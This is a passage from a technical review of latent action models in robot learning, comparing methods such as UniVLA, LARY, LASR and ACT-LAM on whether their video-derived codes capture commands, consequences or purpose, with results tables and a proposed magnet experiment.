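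More video helps only if the two purposes lead to different behaviour. In most household activity they soon do. For example, the person puts the plate where the mug was. But someone who wants to deceive an onlooker will act in ways that fit the false purpose just as well, so the probability stays near the base rate however long the clip is.

A code computed from two frames also doesn't change when the clip is longer, so something else has to summarise the longer stretch. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) averages its model's features over 30 control steps and trains the policy to predict this average from the current image and the instruction. Adding this prediction raised success on six real-robot tasks from 79.8% to 81.9%. The gain is small, and the average still summarises only what happened, so it can be the same whether the mug is stuck or the person is joking.

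A code may not need to contain the purpose of an action. In the general form of a robot policy that Wang and colleagues give, the goal is a separate input, such as an instruction or a picture of the desired result, so the code only has to describe movement. This works for a robot that someone tells what to do, but it doesn't help a monitor that has only the codes. The approach also depends on training clips whose descriptions match what people were really attempting. If a clip of someone pretending to put a cup in a box has the automatic caption "puts the cup in the box", the policy learns the pretence as a way of carrying out that instruction.

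### Codes conditioned on an instruction

Several methods use language to put information about the task into the codes themselves. Bu, Yang and colleagues train the best known of these, UniVLA, in two stages (*Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions*, 2025). Both stages predict DINOv2 features $O$ of a frame about one second later and pass the codes through a codebook.

In the first stage, the inverse and forward models also receive the clip's instruction $\ell$ as a list of numbers from a text encoder:

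$$\hat{O}_{t+k} = \mathrm{FDM}(O_t, z_{\text{TI}}, \ell).$$

The forward model can already infer from "pick up the cup" that the cup will probably rise. The small codebook therefore has little reason to carry this and fills up with what the instruction leaves out, such as camera shake or a passer-by. Bu and colleagues call these codes task-irrelevant (TI). In the second stage they take the instruction away, freeze that codebook, and add a second set of codes with a codebook of its own:

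$$\hat{O}_{t+k} = \mathrm{FDM}(O_t, z_{\text{TI}}, z_{\text{TC}}).$$

The new, task-centric (TC) codes have to supply what the instruction used to supply. Only these become training targets for the policy.

Bu and colleagues tested the separation by pretraining policies on human video alone, with three kinds of code, and then fine-tuning them on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the policies' success rates.

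| Codes | Same scene, different goals | Long tasks | Average of four task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visual change, as in Genie | 77.2% | 69.6% | 82.3% |
| Task-irrelevant | 67.2% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| Task-centric | 90.2% | 79.4% | 88.7% |

The most suggestive results are in the first column, where the goal varies but the objects and their layout stay the same. The task-centric codes beat the Genie-style ones by 13 points there, but by only 1.4 points on the two task sets that vary positions or objects.

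The codes are still unlikely to contain the goal, because the second-stage inverse model receives frames and no text. The information limit from the spoon example therefore applies to purpose as well. If a stuck mug and a joke produce the same frames, they get the same task-centric code. Language affected which visible changes the code keeps, and that is enough to explain the results in the table. The policy receives the instruction anyway, and codes without camera shake are easier to predict from it.

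*LatBot* (2025) infers the codes with a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. Because text guides this encoder, a code can in principle contain a purpose that the frames don't show, though that purpose would come from whoever wrote the text. LatBot's prompt template directs the model to the actions and interactions that drive the scene's changes, which are causes of visible change more than aims.

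### Asking a model what to look at

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, keep LAPO's inverse model but change what the forward model predicts. They give each frame to a vision-language model with a prompt and average the model's internal activations into one vector. The forward model then predicts the later frame's vector instead of its pixels.

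Nikulin and colleagues first checked that a better prediction target could be enough. In ten simulated robot-arm tasks with real video playing in the background, plain LAPO's codes became useless and the success rate fell almost to zero. They then rendered every frame with and without the background video. Both networks still received the cluttered frames, but the forward model had to predict the clean version. The codes became as good as those trained on clean video, and the success rate recovered.

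Clean twins exist only in a simulator, so the prompted vectors have to substitute for them. Nikulin and colleagues compared vision-language models, eight prompts and several ways of extracting the vector in more than 29,000 small training runs. Molmo did best, and some older models beat newer ones. With the full data (5,000 recordings per task and 16 labelled ones), using the prompted vectors as targets raised success up to sixfold over plain LAPO.

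Three of the findings indicate that the targets select relevant motion and don't add knowledge of purpose:

- The best prompt told the model to ignore the background and focus on the robot arm and the task's object. A prompt that stated the task and asked for the arm's next logical action did less well.
- Without background video, success hardly changed. Knowledge of the task's purpose should have been useful there too. Molmo's targets did help on clean video when the code was very short, at 16 numbers, but filtering explains that equally well.
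- UniVLA's training method, rebuilt for the same tasks, brought no improvement. Nikulin and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so the instruction never varied and gave no information about any particular step.

The prompt names the object that matters, which gives a little information about the goal. The experiment could not have detected much more than selection, because scripted experts made all the recordings and none of the recordings showed a feigned action.

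### Kind of action and robot control

*LARY* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing what codes contain at both levels. Its benchmark, LARYBench, tests whether a trained classifier can identify the kind of action in a clip from the codes, using about 1.2 million clips in 151 categories. It separately tests whether a small network can recover the path of a robot's arm from the codes, using 595,000 robot movements.

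| Representation | Human actions named correctly (123 kinds) | Error for the robot's path |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, a video encoder | 80.4% | 0.25 |
| DINOv3, an image encoder | 76.2% | 0.19 |
| LAPA's method on DINOv3 features | 64.2% | 0.60 |
| UniVLA | 19.1% | 0.87 |
| villa-X | 17.8% | 0.87 |
| LAPA | 14.6% | 0.97 |

General-purpose encoders that weren't trained to infer actions beat every latent action model on both tests. Nie and colleagues attribute the weak results of the robot-oriented models to narrow training data and to early constraints on what the codes represent. The comparison isn't quite even, because the encoders describe whole frames without a bottleneck. A classifier that can recognise a jug and a glass has a good chance of guessing "pour" without any information about motion.

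A model that names actions well does not always recover their paths well. V-JEPA 2 is better at naming the action, while DINOv3 is better at recovering the path. LAPA's method, applied to DINOv3 features, names nearly two thirds of the human actions correctly but recovers robot movement poorly.

The first test measures recognition of visible movement, although Nie and colleagues describe it as a test of "semantic intent". They took 106,911 clips from Something-Something V2 and used a vision-language model to replace each original label with the one verb that best defined the clip's movement, so the new labels did not include "pretending". They then removed verbs that do not clearly describe a motion, such as "clean" and "arrange", which describe a result that someone wants.

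The standard scores also overstate how well the codes perform. For models with a codebook, for example, the benchmark uses the continuous features from before the codebook, but a policy receives the bottleneck's output. Liu and colleagues scored five models at both points. Accuracy here is the average for human and robot clips.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Path error before | Path error after |
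|---|---|---|---|---|
| WLA³ | 70.8% | 67.9% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| DiLA | 63.3% | 64.0% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| DreamDojo | 61.6% | 52.4% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| CLAP | 59.2% | 46.8% | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| MVP-LAM | 51.0% | 18.3% | 0.69 | 0.90 |

MVP-LAM loses almost two thirds of its accuracy in the last step, compression. WLA³ keeps nearly all of its accuracy, but its path error rises by a third, so it loses more of the detail needed for control than of the information about the kind of action. Even if a faint sign of purpose reached the features, such as a hesitation before a feigned push, compression could still remove it.

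### A test with a magnet

No published experiment appears to compare the codes for successful, failed and feigned versions of the same action. Something-Something V2 would allow an easy first attempt, but "putting something into something" is the only action with a separate label for each version. Its failures involve objects that don't fit, so a probe could identify them by the objects' size.

A better version needs new recordings. Researchers could put a mug with a steel base on a shelf with an electromagnet underneath, then ask each volunteer to slide the mug. They would secretly switch the magnet on in a random half of these trials, so that the failures are real. In other trials, volunteers would pretend to slide the mug, or reach for sugar just behind it, which would produce some accidents. A force sensor under the mug could confirm who really pushed.

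The researchers would then freeze several latent action models, train probes on the codes from some volunteers' clips, and test them on clips of other volunteers. Successes should be easy to tell from failures, because the mug moves. Telling failure from pretence is harder, and guessing would be right 50% of the time if the two are equally common. Testing human viewers and a video classifier trained on the same clips would show how much evidence the frames contain. If the viewers and classifier do well but the probes don't, the codes have lost that evidence. If none of them beats 50%, the evidence wasn't in the frames. Another probe should receive only the tracked paths of the hand and the mug, since people may move differently when they pretend. If a code does no better than this probe, there is no evidence that it contains anything about purpose beyond the motion.

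The same recordings could show what language contributes. Researchers could train UniVLA once with captions that state the purpose ("tries to move the mug") and once with captions that list only what matters in the picture ("hand, mug"). If both versions improve the codes equally, the gain comes from picking out the relevant parts of the picture. For an encoder like LatBot's, which uses text while it infers a code, researchers could swap the captions of a failure and a pretence. If the code changes with the caption while the frames stay the same, its information about purpose came from the text.

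## What good scores show about a code

Latent action codes leave out forces, hidden side effects and purposes, yet robots often do better with them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, trained the same policy network on the same robot recordings with and without codes. With codes, the network had to predict both the robot's commands and the codes produced by a model based on UniVLA. This raised success on long simulated tasks from 85.8% to 96.6%. On a real arm that picked up objects from a cluttered table, success rose from 47% to 75%. Most of that gain came in scenes arranged differently from those in training, where success rose from 17% to 67%. A control policy with as many extra input positions, but no codes, did no better than the original.

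A code can help in this way even if it is incomplete. It gives the network an extra training target that describes how the scene will change, while the robot still learns how hard to grip from the recorded commands.

### Codes or more practice with commands

*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, from August 2026, covers many more designs. Bu and colleagues (a different team from UniVLA's) tested twelve kinds of code on three simulated benchmarks: LIBERO, LIBERO with altered starting positions, and 12 tasks for a two-armed robot. For each kind, they trained policies by learning codes from video, then training a vision-language model to predict those codes from a frame and an instruction, and finally fitting the model to robot demonstrations with recorded commands.

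In the last stage, a policy can compute its commands from a predicted code or predict them directly from the model's features. Averaged over the benchmarks, using the codes worked better for ten of the twelve kinds of code, but the overall difference was small, 71.1% against 70.0%. The exceptions were codes from a codebook and codes trained to predict optical flow. On standard LIBERO, direct prediction was slightly better for eight of the twelve. Using the codes helped more when the robot started from an altered position, where it was better for nine.

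Both routes start from a model already trained on codes, so this comparison can't show whether codes are worth having. The team tested that on a real arm, with four tasks such as opening a drawer and stacking bowls. The policy built on the code-trained model succeeded in 317 of 400 trials, compared with 259 for the policy built on the original model. The first policy also learned faster, reaching 85% after 10,000 training steps, while the second reached 76% after 40,000. But the code-trained model had also been trained on up to 59 million frames of robot video that the original had not. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with robot scenes rather than from the codes.

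Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, set a harder test by fixing the total amount of training. Each training sample taught the policy either commands or something else, such as codes, so practice on codes replaced practice on commands. The table shows the results when half of the samples taught commands and half taught something else. CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes.

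| First half of training: commands. Second half: | LIBERO | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training is half as long) | 93.2% | 3.97 |
| More commands | 96.5% | 4.31 |
| LAPA's codes | 94.7% | 3.47 |
| Codes built on DINOv2 features | 96.5% | 3.94 |
| Codes built on DINOv3 features | 95.9% | 4.43 |
| Future V-JEPA 2 features, without codes | 98.0% | 4.45 |

(The router mixed the two kinds of sample throughout training, so "half" refers to their share, not their order.) On LIBERO, adding codes helped, but no more than extra training on commands did. On CALVIN, only the codes built on DINOv3 features beat the extra training. On four real-robot tasks, no version with codes beat commands alone, but all three versions that predicted future image features did.

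These results are compatible with the large gains that Lin and colleagues found, because their policy learned both codes and commands from every sample, so learning codes didn't reduce its practice with commands. Both studies used recordings that include commands, but codes are mainly meant for video without commands, where more practice with commands is impossible. Xiang and colleagues' robot experiments with first-person video are better evidence for that use.

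### Two shortcuts to a better prediction

Neither a robot's success nor a low prediction error shows that the robot's codes contain the command. *Beyond Prediction Gain* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes two shortcuts that let a code improve a prediction without containing the command.

A code can score well by recording the current state and phase of the task. If the camera wearer's hand is already against a mug, a push will probably follow. A code that only repeats "hand against mug" can therefore help a predictor that makes poor use of the earlier frame, even though it adds no information about the push beyond what that frame shows.

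The other is the setting, meaning which recording a clip comes from and how far along it is. If the mug usually goes left in Ana's kitchen, a code that identifies the kitchen helps to predict a leftward slide. DreamDojo's codes show signs of this. According to *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026), codes for different actions in the same recording were more alike (average cosine similarity 0.283) than codes for the same action in different recordings (0.132). Two identical frames got a code about half as long as a typical one, even though nothing moves between them.

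A predictor that receives a code may also do better on this test than one without a code simply because it has more inputs.

### How LASR is computed

The Latent Action Support Ratio, or LASR, compares a code with these alternatives. It needs recordings that include the robot's commands and its state, such as the positions of its joints. Zhou and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Choose what to predict. They use two targets, the recorded command and the change in the robot's state over one step.
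2. Divide the recordings into five groups. Three groups serve to fit the predictors, one to choose a control, and one for the final test. The roles rotate until every group has been the test group once.
3. Fit three linear predictors. The first receives only the current state, the second receives the state and the code, and the third receives the state and a control that contains no record of the action. The control is either the time elapsed or the identity of the recording, whichever does better on the fourth group.
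4. Measure each predictor's mean squared error $E$ on the test group, and divide the code's error by the smaller of the other two:

$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{code}}}{\min\{E_{\text{state}},\, E_{\text{control}}\}}.$$

A score below 1 means the code beat both alternatives. Each of the two targets is scored on each of the five test groups, which gives ten scores. GeoLASR is their geometric mean, and WorstLASR is the highest.

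Suppose, for a small example, that there is only one test group and that two codes, A and B, give these errors:

| Target | State only | State and control | State and code A | State and code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Change in state | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

For the command, the control is the stronger alternative, so its error of 0.80 is the divisor. Code A scores $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$ and code B scores $0.90/0.80 = 1.125$. Code B lowers the error by 10%, but elapsed time lowers it by 20%. For the change in state, the control doesn't help, so the divisor is 0.50, and the scores are 0.96 for code A and 0.80 for code B.

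GeoLASR is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.96} \approx 0.85$ for A and $\sqrt{1.125 \times 0.80} \approx 0.95$ for B. Both are below 1, but B's WorstLASR of 1.125 shows that it failed on the command.

LAPA's codes narrowly failed in the same way in one of the team's tests. Adding them to the state lowered the error for the command from 2.3113 to 2.3075 (in units of $10^{-4}$), while the control lowered it to 2.2926. The score was therefore 2.3075/2.2926 = 1.0065.

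### How good and bad codes score

Zhou and colleagues scored five trained models on 49 recordings of a real two-armed robot handling a battery and on five simulated tasks. For reference, they also scored the recorded command, which should do very well, and random numbers, which should do no better than the state alone.

In the simulator, they took four different actions from each starting state. For a second test, they decoded an action from each code, executed it from the same starting state, and checked how often they could identify the right action of the four from the result. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

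| Input scored as a code | GeoLASR, real robot | GeoLASR, simulation | Right action of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded command | 0.000 | 0.000 | Not reported |
| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.688 | 66% |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.860 | 49% |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.831 | 50% |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 0.988 | 27% |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.010 | 25% |
| Random numbers | Not reported | 1.000 | Not reported |
| The later frame itself | Not reported | 0.985 | Not reported |

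The recorded command scores well and random numbers score poorly, as they should, and in simulation the score ranks the five models in the same order as the second test. UniVLA and MVP-LAM do little better than chance. UniVLA's result may be partly due to the test, which used adjacent frames, while UniVLA learned from frames about a second apart. The adjacent frames may have shown very little movement for its codes to describe.

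The last row shows a weakness, because a "code" that copies the later frame narrowly beat both alternatives in all ten comparisons. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a counterexample, since a robot cannot execute a picture of the outcome as a command.

In another test, they separated visible change from action by moving only the object before rendering the later frame, while keeping the command and the robot's own movement the same. At the shelf, this would be the same push with the mug ending up somewhere else. Every one of DiLA's 320 codes changed, and its GeoLASR rose from 0.744 to 0.989. DiLA's codes predicted commands well only while the objects moved as they normally did.

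Good averages also hide failures on particular tasks. When the simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole from the side, DiLA, LAPA and LaWAM all scored above 1.

The score also does not predict whether a policy will succeed. UniVLA's policy completed 477 of 500 simulated attempts, but the codes it produced had a GeoLASR of 1.04. The policy's internal features scored 0.77, so the network contained information about the action even though this test did not detect it in the codes. Zhou and colleagues found no clear relation between LASR and success across tasks and repeated runs, but 95% of attempts succeeded, which left little variation for any score to explain.

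### Better pictures, worse codes

Fu, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* that models with lower prediction error can have worse codes. They attribute this to the usual loss, which doesn't determine which changes the inverse dynamics model extracts or how much the forward dynamics model uses the code. A forward model can predict much of the later frame from the earlier one and mostly ignore the code. It can also copy appearance from the code, as in the swap test. Lee and colleagues note that this copying favors codes that contain even more of the later frame.

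Their model, ACT-LAM, changes both networks:

- The inverse model subtracts one frame's features from the other's. Eight learned queries then each gather information from the patches where relevant change occurs, and the model combines their results into a code of 256 numbers. It has no codebook or penalty on information.
- The forward model turns the code into an action token, a vector that every layer updates together with its description of the scene. The code therefore influences the prediction at each layer in a way that depends on the scene so far.

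Training also penalizes differences between the code for the true later frame and the code for the predicted one. Fu and colleagues then used linear probes to recover commands in two simulated pushing tasks that were not in the training data. PlainLAM, a version of DiLA without its separate pathway for appearance, had the lowest prediction error during training.

| Model | Probe error, Block Pushing | Probe error, Push-T |
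|---|---|---|
| PlainLAM | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| DiLA | 0.037 | 0.009 |
| ACT-LAM | 0.031 | 0.007 |

PlainLAM's errors are more than three times ACT-LAM's, although PlainLAM predicts the later frame better. ACT-LAM's lead over DiLA is small compared with the variation between DiLA's runs. Most of the improvement seems to come from the inverse model. Adding only the inverse model to a simpler baseline lowered the error on Block Pushing from 0.061 to 0.035, while adding only the new forward model lowered it to 0.050.

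To measure how much a forward model uses its codes, Fu and colleagues replaced every code with the same average code and compared the errors:

$$U = \frac{E_{\text{constant}} - E_{\text{code}}}{E_{\text{constant}}}.$$

If the error is 10 with the constant code and 6 with the real ones, $U$ is 40%. Over 15 predicted steps, the new forward model had an average $U$ of 46%, compared with 30% for the best of four conventional designs. But a forward model can depend more on its codes and still predict worse. In a separate comparison on human video, adding the new forward model to the baseline raised the error over 15 steps from 0.656 to 0.788.

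For planning, the team fitted a small network to convert robot commands into codes, then used the forward model to predict the results. ACT-LAM reached 49% of the success rate of a planner with a perfect simulator, and DiLA reached 41%. ACT-LAM did much better than DiLA at pushing a green button but worse at opening a slide.

Unlike Fu and colleagues, Bu and colleagues found that prediction scores tracked robots' success more consistently than probes did. The results may differ because Bu and colleagues mainly varied the bottleneck within one design, whereas Fu and colleagues compared different designs. Bu and colleagues also trained their probes for only 50 steps. They recommend using both kinds of score only for rough screening, and only to compare codes of the same length.

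Other measures have similar limits. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) points out that a world model can score well on image similarity even if its encoder never captured the action. *CLAW* (2026) measures leakage by testing whether a code works better in the scene it came from than in other scenes, but warns that a score near zero can have two causes. The code may contain no scene information or, presumably, the forward model may be ignoring its codes.

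### Four claims and their evidence

A code can satisfy one claim in the table and fail another. PlainLAM predicts the later frame better than ACT-LAM but is much worse at revealing the command. UniVLA's policy works well with codes that fail LASR.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do existing scores test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code predicts the next frame | Lower error on unseen video than the same forward model has with a constant code | Yes. Prediction error with this comparison is enough |
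| The code contains the command | Recorded commands for unseen clips, and a better prediction of them than the current state or a non-action control allows | In part. An ordinary probe lacks these comparisons. LASR has them, but a copy of the later frame can pass |
| The code helps a policy | An otherwise identical policy that had the same data and amount of training but no codes | Yes, when a study includes that policy. Success rates alone do not |
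| The code reveals every consequence | Sensors that record what the camera misses, and a separate test for each consequence | No |

The last claim is false for any code computed from ordinary frames alone, but researchers could test a narrower version by changing LASR's target from the command to a consequence, such as the measured grip force or whether the spoon fell. The score would then show whether a code predicts that consequence better than the current state and the elapsed time do. Each consequence would need its own recordings, so any that nobody thought to record would remain untested.
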